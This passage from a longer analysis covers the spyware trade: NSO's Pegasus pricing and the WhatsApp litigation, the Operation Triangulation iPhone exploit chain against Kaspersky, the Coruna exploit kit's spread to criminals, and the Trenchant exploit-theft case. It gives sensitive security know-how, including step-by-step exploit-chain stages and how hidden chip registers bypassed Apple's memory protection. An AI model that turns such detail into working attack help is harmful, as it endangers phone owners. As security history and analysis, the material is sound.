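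NSO could charge so little per phone because its customers shared the cost of research. Profit's *Meta wins $168 million verdict against Israeli spyware firm NSO Group* reports that the company had a 140-person research team and a $50 million budget. Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025) adds that NSO admitted spending tens of millions of dollars a year on ways to install its spyware through messaging apps, browsers and operating systems. About seven standard licences would have covered the $50 million. A government that wanted its own equivalent capability would have had to recruit and pay the whole team.

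NSO executives acknowledged that Pegasus's financial value depended on zero-click installation, according to *WhatsApp lawyers press NSO executives on deployment of 'invisible' Pegasus spyware* (Swift, 2025).

Customers needed little skill to use the system. A former employee of NSO's American affiliate testified that customers entered a phone number and pressed "Install", and the system did the rest. An executive said NSO had set up the WhatsApp accounts and controlled the servers. NSO disputed WhatsApp's conclusions from this testimony. Its spokesman told The Record that only clients operate the system and that NSO's staff cannot see the intelligence those clients collect.

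### A penalty smaller than one licence

The court found NSO liable in December 2024. The following May, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167.3 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton then cut the punitive damages to $4 million, as CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports. This reduced the total NSO owed to about $4.4 million, which is less than the standard price of one licence.

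Hamilton also permanently banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, which was potentially much more damaging. NSO had argued that the ban could put it out of business. She wrote in the *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that NSO had repeatedly redesigned its software to avoid detection and get around WhatsApp's security fixes. WhatsApp's lawyers counted three installation methods and said NSO came back each time one stopped working, even after WhatsApp had sued. NSO's head of research, Tamir Gazneli, answered "this is our business" when the lawyers asked him whether the company still worked on circumventing WhatsApp's security.

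NSO has appealed the rulings on liability, damages and the ban, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, WhatsApp accused NSO of breaking the ban by trying to lure people into downloading spyware. If this is true, NSO was also using a simpler method that depends on the victim making a mistake.

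Hamilton declined to hold NSO in contempt in October 2026. WhatsApp had relied on one investigator's statement that 23 accounts resembled earlier NSO test accounts, and it would not explain in detail how he had found them. Smalley reports that WhatsApp feared the details would help spyware companies avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own case over a similar concern. Companies that detect spyware may therefore struggle to prove it in court without revealing their detection methods.

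### Why governments used it on activists

FORCEDENTRY was probably among the best iPhone exploits in the world, but NSO's government customers did not keep it for their most valuable targets. They used it against dissidents as well as diplomats, including on an activist's phone.

The main reason is probably that the customer who chose the target did not own the exploit. In the rule from the first section, qL is the expected loss from discovery. A state that uses its own exploit bears all of this loss. When an NSO customer exposed FORCEDENTRY, NSO had to pay for a replacement, and every other customer who relied on the exploit lost it too. The customer who exposed it lost only its own access, and only until NSO had a new exploit. It had already paid its licence fee, so it had a strong incentive to keep all 15 places in use.

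NSO had more reason to be careful, but the risk from a typical infection may have looked small. As an invented example, if replacing the exploit cost $10 million and one infection in 2,000 led to discovery, each infection would cost NSO $5,000 on average, which a $7 million licence would easily cover. Infecting activists is riskier because groups such as Citizen Lab examine their phones. If one in 100 of those infections led to discovery, the average cost would rise to $100,000. Marczak and colleagues argue that NSO's business has this problem because selling to governments that abuse the spyware helps watchdogs find it. The only surcharge disclosed at the trial was for phones abroad, and there is no sign that NSO charged more for targets who were likely to expose it.

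An iPhone exploit is also less worth saving than many other tools. Apple can close a flaw by accident when it changes its software, as may have happened with KISMET. Beer found that BLASTPASS's memory arrangement seemed to work on only a small range of iOS versions, so NSO would have had to keep adapting it even if nobody discovered it. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a tool with such low persistence should be used early, even when the stakes are modest.

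The stakes may have looked higher to the customers, however, because an authoritarian government may care more about a critic's contacts than about a foreign ministry's files. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) cites Knight Institute figures that attackers used Pegasus at least 226 times against journalists and other staff at the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro between June 2020 and November 2021. The attacks became more frequent in the days before the outlet published major investigations, which suggests that the attackers badly wanted to know what the journalists had found. It is not clear which exploits the attackers used.

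A cheaper method might also have failed. In 2016, NSO's customers were still sending targets text messages with malicious links, and Citizen Lab exposed the practice. Activists who had learned not to open such links would have been hard to infect without a zero-click exploit. So under the rule, it can make sense to use an expensive tool even on an activist.

It is unclear whether most of FORCEDENTRY's targets were activists, because Citizen Lab works with civil society and is much more likely to examine a dissident's phone than a general's or a drug trafficker's. The WhatsApp trial also did not establish what share of the earlier exploit's 1,400 targets were activists, because Hamilton kept their identities and occupations from the jury. NSO may also have had better exploits that it offered only to some customers, or that nobody has detected.

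## Operation Triangulation: iPhone spyware against Kaspersky staff

Operation Triangulation was an espionage campaign that put spyware on iPhones in Russia, including those of Kaspersky employees. Like FORCEDENTRY, it began with a zero-click iMessage exploit. The attackers used four zero-days, one of them in a publicly undocumented hardware feature of Apple's chips. Kaspersky, which had exposed the Equation Group eight years earlier, discovered the campaign in early 2023, but nobody has proved who ran it.

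Kaspersky monitored traffic on its separate Wi-Fi network for mobile devices. Its analysts noticed several iPhones at the Moscow headquarters behaving in the same odd way. Each phone contacted Apple's iMessage servers and downloaded what could have been a small attachment. It exchanged data with an unfamiliar server for less than a minute, then with another for longer. The activity stopped when the owner restarted the phone.

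The attack was still going on when Kaspersky (2023) published its first report on 1 June 2023. The oldest traces dated from 2019, so the campaign had probably run for about four years before Kaspersky noticed it. The analysts could look back that far because iPhone backups contain dated records of activity, and these records move with the owner's data to a new phone.

### Why attack a security company?

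The attackers infected the phones of dozens of employees in top and middle management. *Russia says US hacked thousands of Apple phones in spy plot* (Faulconbridge, 2023) quotes Kaspersky as "quite confident" that it was not the main target. The company did not say what the attackers wanted from it.

The attackers may have targeted Kaspersky staff to learn which hacking groups the company was investigating and which malware its products would soon detect. A state that knows this can replace its tools before they are detected, as the NSA reportedly did before Kaspersky exposed the Equation Group.

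But a security company is also one of the riskiest places to use an advanced tool, because its staff record network traffic and know how to analyze malware. A diplomat whose phone behaves strangely will probably just restart it. In the rule from the first section, q, the added chance of losing the tool, is therefore unusually high. The loss, L, includes the attackers' access to everyone else they are spying on with the same tool. If Kaspersky was right that it was a secondary target, the attackers endangered their main operation to reach it. They may still have thought the risk worthwhile, and four years of access to the company's managers could have been very valuable.

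### From a silent message to control of the phone

Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), three Kaspersky researchers, described the full exploit chain at a hacker conference in Hamburg in December 2023. The version they recovered was designed for iPhones with iOS versions up to 16.2. It worked as follows:

1. The attackers sent an iMessage with an attachment disguised as a design for the Apple Watch's clock face. The message was malformed, so the phone processed it without showing an alert.
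2. The attachment exploited the phone's software for drawing TrueType fonts, which contain small programs that fit letters to the screen. One of the instructions available to these programs, ADJUST, existed only in Apple's software. Apple had included it since the early 1990s without documenting it. A flaw in this instruction (CVE-2023-41990) let the attackers run their own code.
3. This code launched a much larger exploit of about 11,000 lines, written in JavaScript. Some of the steps in between used the same Apple filtering language as FORCEDENTRY.
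4. The JavaScript exploit attacked the kernel, the core of the operating system. A number in the kernel's memory-management code could grow too large for the space reserved for it (CVE-2023-32434). The attackers used this mistake to read and change the phone's physical memory.
5. Apple's Page Protection Layer still guarded the most sensitive parts of that memory. The exploit got past it by writing to undocumented hardware registers (CVE-2023-38606).
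6. The attackers could now have installed their spyware. Instead, the exploit erased its traces, opened the Safari browser invisibly and loaded a web page.
7. The page ran a validator. If the phone passed, the attackers' server sent an exploit for Safari (CVE-2023-32435).
8. The Safari exploit started another kernel exploit, which used CVE-2023-32434 and CVE-2023-38606 again. A second validator then checked the phone and downloaded the implant.

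The attackers therefore took control of each phone twice. The two kernel exploits were both very large and attacked the same flaws, but otherwise had almost no code in common. Larin and colleagues do not explain this apparently wasted effort. The attackers may already have had a complete chain for Safari, which they could use against anyone who opened a malicious page, and later added the iMessage exploit to open the page without the victim's help. Separate teams may also have built the two halves.

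The researchers had already reported more than thirty zero-days that attackers were using against Adobe, Apple, Google and Microsoft products, and they called this the most sophisticated attack chain they had ever seen. Google's Beer and Groß had been almost as impressed by FORCEDENTRY. Both chains required deep knowledge of Apple's software, but the Triangulation attackers also knew something about Apple's hardware that outsiders had no obvious way to learn.

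### What the undocumented registers did

The kernel keeps page tables, which record whether a program may read a block of memory, change it or run it as code. An attacker who can edit these tables can give malicious code almost any permission. On recent iPhones, the Page Protection Layer stops most of the kernel from changing the tables, so an attacker who can write to ordinary kernel memory still doesn't have full control of the phone.

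The attackers got around this protection by having a different part of the chip write the data. A phone's main processor controls the other components through registers, small storage locations that act like switches and dials. Each register has an address, as ordinary memory does, and writing a number to that address changes what the component does. The exploit used registers that belonged to a coprocessor in the graphics hardware:

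1. It identified the phone's chip, which could be any main iPhone chip from the A12 to the A16, and made sure the graphics hardware had power.
2. It halted the coprocessor through a debugging register.
3. It switched on a hidden feature through two more registers.
4. To change 64 bytes of protected memory, it first sent part of the destination address. It then sent the data in eight pieces, followed by the rest of the address and a 20-bit check code.
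5. The hardware wrote the data directly to that address, and the Page Protection Layer did not stop it.

The exploit calculated the check code in two halves of ten bits, one for each 32 bytes of data. A table assigns a ten-bit number to each of the 256 bits in those 32 bytes. The exploit combined the numbers for all the bits that were 1 using XOR, one of the operations in FORCEDENTRY's pixel computer. The first two numbers in the table are 0000000111 and 0000001011, so if only the first two bits of the data were 1, that half of the code would be 0000001100.

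Larin and colleagues looked for public traces of these registers. Apple's firmware contains a file that lists the addresses of the phone's components, but most of the addresses in the exploit were missing from it. They also found nothing in Apple's published source code, the kernel, the startup software or the coprocessor's firmware. The table of ten-bit numbers did not appear in a large collection of other programs. Apple's M1 chip for Macs has the same feature, so they monitored the registers on a Mac, but macOS never used them.

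The researchers had to work out from the exploit which component the registers controlled. It appeared to be the graphics coprocessor, because the addresses were close to its known registers, the exploit began by setting its power, and it crashed when the researchers tried to access the unknown addresses. An outsider without the exploit would have had no manual or existing program to learn from, and no reason to look at those addresses.

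### How the attackers might have known

Larin and colleagues guessed that Apple's engineers or factories used the feature for testing or debugging, or that it was in the finished chip by mistake. They did not know whether Apple had designed it or obtained it from another company.

The debugging explanation became more likely in January 2024, when Hector Martin, a well-known hardware hacker, recognised the check code as an error-correcting code. Hardware stores such codes alongside data to detect and repair bits that have changed by accident. The researchers had thought the code might be a simple secret to keep outsiders from using the feature. They now concluded that the feature gave direct access to the chip's cache, the small, fast memory that holds copies of data in use. Engineers testing a cache would have an ordinary reason to write both the data and its error-correcting code.

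It also became more plausible that the attackers had found the feature by experiment. They could have tested blocks of data in which only one bit was 1. The correct code for such a block is one entry in the table, and a ten-bit entry has 1,024 possible values. Finding all 256 entries would take at most 262,144 attempts. Even if every wrong guess crashed the phone and wasted a minute, they could have finished in less than four days with fifty phones.

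Before they could use the table, the attackers would have had to know that the feature existed, which registers controlled it and in what order to use them. Apple's published code shows how to halt a processor core through a debugging register like the one in the exploit. The code for starting the core again isn't public. The researchers thought that someone could find it by trial and error, but they could not say the same of the registers that performed the protected write.

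Apple might also have revealed the feature by accident, in firmware or source code that it later corrected. Larin had once found a similar feature in the Blu-ray drives of Sony's PlayStation consoles because older firmware still used it. But the graphics coprocessor had appeared only in Apple's recent chips, and he doubted that any firmware on phones sold to the public had ever used the hidden registers.

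Some readers of the Kaspersky post suggested that the attackers had obtained Apple's internal test software or had someone in its supply chain. Either would be the simplest explanation for the attackers' detailed knowledge, and intelligence agencies do steal documents and recruit insiders. But nobody has produced evidence of a theft or an informant.

Others suspected that Apple had deliberately built the feature as a backdoor. It would be a strange backdoor, because it is useless until an attacker has already broken into the phone and gained access to kernel memory. If Apple had been helping, the attackers should not have needed a mistake in thirty-year-old font software to get in. An Apple employee could still have passed on information about the feature without the company's knowledge.

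Apple blocked the registers in iOS 16.6 by adding their addresses to a list that the kernel checks before allowing access. The other entries in the list have descriptive names, but Apple obscured the names of these. When a journalist asked about the feature, Apple sent only the release notes for its patch, according to The Record's *Spyware attack chain used previously unknown iPhone hardware feature, report says*. Apple may have wanted to avoid helping other attackers, but its silence has left the main question unanswered.

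Raiu had overstated the need for inside help with the Equation Group's disk firmware, which is a good reason to be careful about assuming it here. Academics rewrote a disk's firmware without such help, but they could study firmware that contained the relevant functions. No known software on the iPhone used the hidden registers, so the case for inside information is stronger for Triangulation, though still unproven.

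### Two validators and an implant that a restart removed

The attackers checked each phone twice before they installed the implant. One check was a script on a web page that tested the browser's features and did some arithmetic. It also drew a yellow triangle on a pink background and added up the values of the pixels. Devices draw the same image slightly differently, so the result helps identify the hardware and software. Kaspersky named the campaign after the triangle.

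The second validator, a program that ran after the Safari and kernel exploits, collected the phone number, Apple account, running processes and installed apps. It also looked for signs that the owner had removed Apple's restrictions, as researchers often do, and deleted crash reports and any records of messages from 40 Apple accounts the attackers used. Kaspersky believes both validators were meant to keep the zero-days and the implant away from security researchers.

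The order of the chain limited how well the attackers could protect their exploits. By the time the first validator ran, the phone had already received the exploits for the font flaw, the kernel flaw and the hardware registers, so the validator could protect only one of the four zero-days, the one in Safari. The Equation Group also had to use an exploit before its DoubleFantasy validator could run. But the Triangulation attackers exposed their rarest technique before they had checked anything about the phone itself, and had to rely on deleting the message afterwards.

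The implant, which Kaspersky named TriangleDB, stayed only in the phone's memory, so restarting the phone removed it. Otherwise, it deleted itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended the period. It had 24 commands for tasks such as copying files, stealing saved passwords and tracking the phone's location. Kaspersky found that it could also load extra modules, which it kept only in memory.

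The attackers usually began by using the implant to retrieve logs that might contain signs of the infection, then deleted these logs from the phone. The microphone module recorded for three hours by default, but only if the battery was more than 10 percent charged. The attackers could set it to stop when the screen came on or when someone was capturing the phone's system logs. Other modules copied WhatsApp, Telegram and text messages, or searched information about photos, including the estimated age and sex of the people in them.

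Some of this code was probably much older than the traces from 2019. Several modules had separate instructions for versions of iOS before 8.0, which few people still used after 2015. The implant and the second validator also contained functions for Macs, though Kaspersky had not found an infected Mac. Evidently the attackers had maintained these tools for years and could use them against different Apple devices.

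Keeping the implant in memory left less evidence on the phone, but the attackers had to send the iMessage exploit again after each restart, which gave defenders more chances to catch it. If, hypothetically, 30 employees each restarted their phones once a month and each new infection had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the exploit, the chance of exposure after a year and 360 infections would be about 30 percent. Kaspersky thought the limits of iOS were the most likely reason the implant could not survive a restart, so the attackers may not have had a choice.

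The malware changed a settings file so that attempts to update iOS failed with an error message. This kept the phone vulnerable to the next infection, but the error was easy for victims to notice and gave them a reason to ask for help.

### How Kaspersky caught the tools

The validators checked the phones, which probably did not look like research devices because they were employees' ordinary phones. However, Kaspersky first detected the attack on its Wi-Fi network, and the attackers could not erase its records of the phones' traffic by deleting files from the phones.

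The traffic was encrypted, and the usual forensic tools did not work on recent iPhones, so the analysts examined backups instead. Because they assumed the attackers could listen through the phones' microphones and read employees' messages, they met in person and put phones in flight mode or in bags that blocked radio signals.

The attackers had deleted the malicious messages but missed other records. A log of data use listed a process called BackupAgent, which Apple had abandoned years before and which should not have run. Just before it appeared, a folder for message attachments had changed, but the folder was empty. These traces let the analysts identify infected phones, though they still did not have the malware.

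Kaspersky then tried to capture it during new infections:

1. The analysts connected targeted employees' Apple accounts to a Mac that recorded incoming messages. The attackers infected one of the employees' phones again, but the Mac recorded nothing, and the analysts never found out why.
2. They sent the phones' traffic through their own server, which could decrypt connections to the attackers' servers. During the next infection, they captured the validator script. The script encrypted its own messages with a random key, so they altered it on its way to the phone to make it use a key they knew.
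3. The attackers infected a phone once more and sent the exploits for Safari and the kernel, followed by the second validator. Its instructions for deleting traces mentioned a watch-face file, which told the analysts what kind of attachment to look for.
4. iPhones download an encrypted attachment from Apple and receive the key separately in the message. The analysts changed a few bytes of the attachment during the download. The download failed, so the exploit could not run and delete the evidence, and the key stayed in the phone's message database. They took the key from a backup and decrypted the original attachment.
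5. They disabled the encryption in the second validator to get the implant. They then replaced an encryption key in the implant with their own, so they could read the attackers' commands and collect the modules.

The analysts were able to obtain the exploits because the attackers kept reinfecting the phones. The attackers' validators evidently failed to detect that the phones were sending traffic through Kaspersky's server. If the attackers had stopped after the first few infections, the analysts would have known about the campaign but might never have obtained the exploits. The researchers who found FORCEDENTRY had recovered only the first part of that attack, because the server with the final spyware was no longer available when they examined the files.

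Kaspersky took about half a year to collect the whole chain. SecurityWeek's *Mysterious Apple SoC Feature Exploited to Hack Kaspersky Employee iPhones* reports that Apple patched three of the flaws in June and July 2023. The attackers could no longer use any of the four zero-days on updated phones, and Kaspersky published details of the attackers' implant, servers and Apple accounts.

The attackers ran some version of the operation for about four years. Nobody has obtained the exploits used in 2019, so it is unclear how long the operation relied on the four flaws that Kaspersky recovered. The attackers may have replaced parts of the exploit chain several times as Apple changed its software.

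### The accusation against the United States and Apple

Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) blamed the United States the same day Kaspersky published its first report. Interfax's *Russia's FSB says it uncovered U.S. security services' operation involving Apple devices* quotes the FSB as saying that several thousand iPhones were infected. Some reportedly had SIM cards registered to embassies in Russia, including those of NATO members, former Soviet countries, Israel and China.

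The FSB also said the operation proved that Apple worked closely with American intelligence, including the NSA. Apple replied that it had "never worked with any government to insert a backdoor into any Apple product". Fortune (2023) noted that Apple's spokesperson did not comment on whether attackers had broken into any Russian iPhones. The NSA declined to comment.

The FSB published no evidence for either accusation. Axios' *Russia accuses U.S. of hacking thousands of iPhones* (2023) points out that Western governments commonly release technical details when they blame another state for spying, so that others can look for the same malware. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian security policy expert, called statements like the FSB's "quasi-attribution", because they are fairly specific but lack technical detail.

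The FSB and Kaspersky were probably describing the same campaign. Russia's computer security agency said the technical signs in both cases matched, according to The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices to spy on diplomats* (2023), and a senior Kaspersky researcher also thought the two were related. This supports the FSB's claim that it had found real malware, but does not show who made it. Kaspersky could not confirm the number of victims.

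It is also unclear how the FSB learned of the campaign. Igor Kuznetsov, a Kaspersky researcher, told Reuters that the company had discovered the attack independently and had not shared its findings with Russia's computer emergency team until the day of the announcement. Russian media had reported in March that the president's administration had told its staff to stop using iPhones. The authorities may have known about the attack by then, or may just have distrusted American phones.

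Kaspersky did not attribute the attack to any country. Kuznetsov said it was "very hard to attribute anything to anyone", and the company had not changed its position by December 2023, when it understood almost the whole chain. It had also declined to name a country in its report on the Equation Group. Kaspersky had other reasons to be cautious, because the US government had barred its products from federal agencies as a security threat, and many people abroad would have distrusted an accusation from a Moscow company that matched the FSB's.

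The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023), an entry in the American think tank's database of cyber operations, lists the United States as the suspected sponsor. But it relies on the Russian accusation, so it adds no independent evidence.

The circumstantial case for American involvement is still fairly good. Russian officials, foreign diplomats in Moscow and Kaspersky's managers would all interest American intelligence, and the United States had the skills and money to build such an exploit chain. The reported victims from allied countries do not rule out an American operation, since the NSA had allegedly bugged Angela Merkel's phone. But another capable state could have wanted the same information, and a commercial vendor may have built some of the tools.

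The best new evidence came from an exploit kit called Coruna. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) reported that the kit contained an updated version of a Triangulation kernel exploit. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reported that researchers thought the kit might have originated in the United States.

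## Coruna: how tools related to Triangulation reached criminals

Coruna is a kit of iPhone exploits that at least three groups used in 2025. A surveillance company's customer used it to spy on selected targets, a suspected Russian espionage group used it to attack Ukrainians, and criminals in China used it to steal cryptocurrency. Google and the mobile security company iVerify disclosed the kit in March 2026.

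### An exploit for almost every old iPhone

Google's Threat Intelligence Group (2026) counted five full exploit chains in Coruna, with 23 exploits in total. The chains target iOS versions from 13.0 (September 2019) through 17.2.1 (December 2023). They begin in the browser, so the victim has to open a web page containing the kit, whereas Triangulation's chain began with a silent message.

| Layer | Exploits | Purpose |
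|---|---|---|
| Browser | 5 | Control the process that displays web pages |
| Pointer authentication | 5 | Get past a check on memory addresses that would stop the attackers' code |
| Sandbox | 2 | Leave the restricted environment around the browser |
| Kernel | 6 | Gain control of the core of the operating system |
| Page Protection Layer | 5 | Change the most strongly protected memory |

One of Google's six kernel entries only leaks information, which is probably why Kaspersky counts five kernel exploits.

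A script on the page first checked that the phone was real and identified its model and iOS version. The kit then downloaded the matching exploits. On an iPhone with iOS 15.5, for example, it could use jacurutu in the browser, breezy15 against pointer authentication, Photon or Gruber in the kernel, and Carbone against the Page Protection Layer. The kit stopped if the owner was browsing privately or had switched on Lockdown Mode, Apple's optional high-security setting.

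None of the browser exploits worked on iOS 17.3, which Apple released on 22 January 2024. Google first saw the kit in February 2025, so everyone it observed using the kit was attacking people who had not updated their phones for a year or more. Some of the flaws were zero-days when the developers wrote the exploits, but by 2025 the kit had lost most of its value for any state with newer tools.

### From selected targets to anyone with an old phone

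In February 2025, Google captured parts of an exploit chain that a surveillance company's customer was using in highly targeted attacks. Google did not name the company or the customer.

That summer, the same code appeared in a hidden frame on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including online shops and sites for industrial equipment and local services. The attackers were a suspected Russian espionage group that Google calls UNC6353. They sent the exploits only to selected iPhone users in one area. Google recovered three browser exploits before the server went offline and helped Ukraine's computer emergency team clean the websites.

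At the end of the year, Google found the kit on many fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. The group behind the websites, UNC6691, attacked visitors regardless of location. Google retrieved the whole kit from these websites. It then noticed that the group had once used the developers' debug version, in which the exploits and their internal names were readable. From those names, Google learned that the developers probably called the kit Coruna.

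The criminals had added their own payload. It looked for QR codes in images and for phrases such as "backup phrase" and "bank account" in the owner's notes, and it had modules for 18 cryptocurrency wallet apps. Its log messages were in Chinese, and Google thought an AI model might have written some of them. The exploits had detailed comments in native English, so different people probably wrote the exploits and the payload.

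iVerify called this the first observed mass exploitation of phones by a criminal group with tools that a state had probably built. The change in behaviour makes sense in terms of the earlier rule. A spy service checks its victims because it wants to use the exploit again, so L, the value of the operations it would lose, is high. The criminals had a kit that already failed on updated phones, and it would reach fewer people every month. They had little to lose by being discovered and good reason to infect as many phones as possible.

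Nobody has explained how the kit moved between the three groups. Google suspected an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits. The groups may have obtained the kit in a different order from the one in which Google noticed them.

### Coruna after its disclosure

Google's publication warned iPhone owners, but the attacks continued. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) described an operation that bought online advertisements to infect iPhones. Between 12 May and 17 November 2026, they linked more than 480 advertising domains to it, with targets in over 47 countries. The operation's software chose among up to four exploit kits based on the visitor's iOS version, and credited each stolen wallet to the advertising channel that brought in the victim.

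DarkSword, another of the four kits, is also advanced and has spread in the same way as Coruna. It works on iPhones running some versions of iOS 18. According to SecurityWeek's *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Likely an Update to Operation Triangulation*, the Russian group that used Coruna in Ukraine had also used DarkSword, and somebody published a version of it on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2026.

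*An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a criminal group that used both kits on web traffic bought from an operation called DeadTag. DeadTag had re-registered more than 660 expired domains from which thousands of websites still loaded code. Those websites received an estimated 135 million visits a month. This indicates how many people the network could reach, but most of them would have had other devices or newer software. The researchers did not report how many phones the attackers infected.

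### How Kaspersky connected the two sets of tools

Two of Coruna's exploits used flaws that had been zero-days in Triangulation: the kernel memory flaw and the hidden hardware registers. This overlap alone proved little, because details of both flaws had been public for years and researchers had written their own exploits for them without seeing the Triangulation code.

Some addresses Google had published were still delivering the kit, so Kaspersky could download and decrypt all its parts. On 26 March 2026, it reported that one of the five kernel exploits was an updated version of the one from Triangulation. Two of the other four dated from after Triangulation's exposure. All five used the same framework and shared code, and there were similarities in other parts of the kit.

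The updated exploit checked for iOS 17.2 and for Apple's A17 and M3 chips, all of which came out in late 2023. It also checked for iOS 16.5 beta 4, the test version in which Kaspersky says Apple had blocked this exploit. The checks for the late-2023 releases served no purpose, because the exploit no longer worked on newer phones. Kaspersky's explanation is that the developers compiled all five exploits from the same source code, so when they updated the newer exploits to support new phones, the old one gained that support too.

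The framework also had a place for exploits against older 32-bit devices, but the exploit files were missing. Its developers had probably worked on it for many years. Triangulation's code for versions of iOS before 8.0 also suggests this.

In its announcement, Kaspersky (2026) was confident that the same author had created the kernel exploits in both operations. Its researcher Boris Larin said the "original developers" had continued to expand the code. There is strong evidence that whoever built Coruna had Triangulation's source code. A rival that had only captured the finished exploit during an attack, as Buckeye may have done with an Equation Group tool, would have struggled to rebuild it from source code shared with four other exploits. But source code can be sold or stolen, and engineers change employers. A second team could have taken over the whole framework, so the code does not quite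 prove that the exploits had the same author.

The code is much weaker evidence about who ran Triangulation, and Kaspersky still did not name a country. A government might have built the exploits for itself, or a contractor might have sold them to one customer or several. An investigator who had only Coruna's exploits could not have told whether the surveillance customer, the Russian group or the Chinese criminals were using them.

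### Did an American contractor build it?

iVerify found similarities between Coruna and earlier frameworks from developers affiliated with the US government. The native English comments fit an American origin, but they would also fit a developer in Britain or Australia, or a company that hired English speakers.

Two former employees of the American defence company L3Harris told the news site TechCrunch that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of Coruna, according to TechNadu's *US Contractor Trenchant Reportedly Linked to Global iPhone Hacking Toolkit Coruna*. One said that Coruna was "definitely an internal name of a component". This matches the name in the debug version, but Google had published that name before the employees spoke, so the match is not independent confirmation. The claim is plausible and comes from people who knew the company's iPhone tools, but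 no public document supports it.

L3Harris formed Trenchant from two Australian firms, Azimuth and Linchpin Labs, which it bought in 2018. Trenchant sells to intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If it also built Triangulation's exploits, one of those five governments probably ran the campaign. That would make the Russian accusation against the United States more credible, but it would not show which of the five was responsible or support the separate accusation that Apple helped.

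### The case against Peter Williams

When Google disclosed Coruna, prosecutors had already charged Trenchant's former general manager, Peter Williams, who had sold some of the company's tools to a Russian broker. In *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice accused him of stealing seven trade secrets between April 2022 and June 2025 and passing on an eighth in the summer of 2025, all for a buyer in Russia. It referred to his employers only as "Company One" and "Company Two".

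He pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 and admitted using his access to the contractor's secure network to steal at least eight "cyber-exploit components", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The contractor had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. The buyer advertises that it resells exploits to customers including the Russian government. Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

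*Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*, by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, gives more detail from the statement of facts that accompanied the plea. Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network. Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive at the offices in Washington and Sydney, then moved it to a personal computer. There he removed anything that could identify him or the company, and sent the encrypted code to the broker. He signed the contracts as "John Taylor".

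The first contract was worth about $240,000, and one from December 2023 was worth $2 million. In total, the broker promised him more than $4 million and paid him at least $1.3 million in initial payments. He sold at least one more tool after learning that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians.

Trenchant discovered in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, and it put Williams in charge of an internal investigation. The investigators concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network, though a former employee had connected an air-gapped device to the internet. Trenchant also dismissed one of Williams's subordinates, who told TechCrunch that he later learned the company suspected him of leaking Chrome exploits. He denied leaking them. In June 2025, Williams delivered his last stolen tool to the broker, days before he met the FBI to discuss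 the theft. In August, he confessed when agents showed him their evidence.

The US Treasury sanctioned the broker, a St Petersburg firm called Operation Zero, on the day of the sentencing. The Stack reported that the Treasury said the firm had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury also sanctioned a suspected member of the Trickbot criminal gang for helping the firm's owner, according to Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* in Zero Day. The broker therefore had at least one apparent link to organised crime, though not to the Chinese group that used Coruna.

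### Did Williams sell Coruna?

Neither the prosecutors nor the court publicly identified the eight components that Trenchant's manager sold, or mentioned Coruna. The evidence that he sold parts of the kit is circumstantial. Former employees say Trenchant built part of it. The manager sold exploits to a broker that supplies the Russian government, and a suspected Russian espionage group later used the kit in Ukraine.

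The best additional clue is the $2 million contract, whose price prosecutors connected to a public offer the buyer made in September 2023. Operation Zero's announcement that month was about exploits for mobile phones, so Williams probably sold at least one phone exploit. He signed the contract in December 2023, the month Apple released the newest iOS version that Coruna could attack. The offer and the date are consistent with a sale of Coruna, but they would also fit the sale of another phone exploit.

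His lawyer argued that he had sold only the products he thought "least likely to create harm", a description that poorly fits a kit for hacking four years' worth of iPhone software. But the lawyer was seeking a shorter sentence, and prosecutors described the tools as incredibly powerful. Given the suspicion about Chrome exploits, some of the stolen tools may also have had nothing to do with iPhones.

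Even if Williams sold part of Coruna, his sales would not explain everything. Google first saw the kit being used by a surveillance company's customer, and nobody knows how that company got it. The Chinese criminals also had a debug version, which a victim who recorded an attack would not normally have captured. It more likely came from someone with access to the developers' files, possibly Williams, or from a customer who had received them.

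### Exposure cost less than theft

Triangulation's operators lost their zero-days when Kaspersky discovered the operation in 2023, but the developers still had their framework. By about the end of the year they had written two more kernel exploits, which they could fit into the existing code instead of starting again. Losing an exploit therefore sets back a team with a good framework less than the price of a complete chain would suggest.

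A tool can be stolen even if no victim has discovered it. Trenchant did not learn of the leak until two and a half years after Williams's first deal. During that time, its government customers could have relied on exploits that a rival's supplier already had. The case resembles the Shadow Brokers leak, except that Williams sold the tools in secret, so no public release warned software makers.

Williams estimated that the loss of two of the eight tools had cost Trenchant about $35 million. Prosecutors asked for that sum in restitution, but the court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, Zero Day reported in May 2026. The companies' figures are sealed, so the true loss is uncertain. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for the exposure of Triangulation, but the theft looks like the more serious loss if the stolen tools were as valuable as prosecutors claimed.

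The broker's costs were much lower. It promised Williams an average of about $500,000 per tool, and the full $4 million is less than half of RAND's budget ceiling for a single OC4 operation. Some of the money was for continued support from Williams, who knew the tools. In one contract, he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

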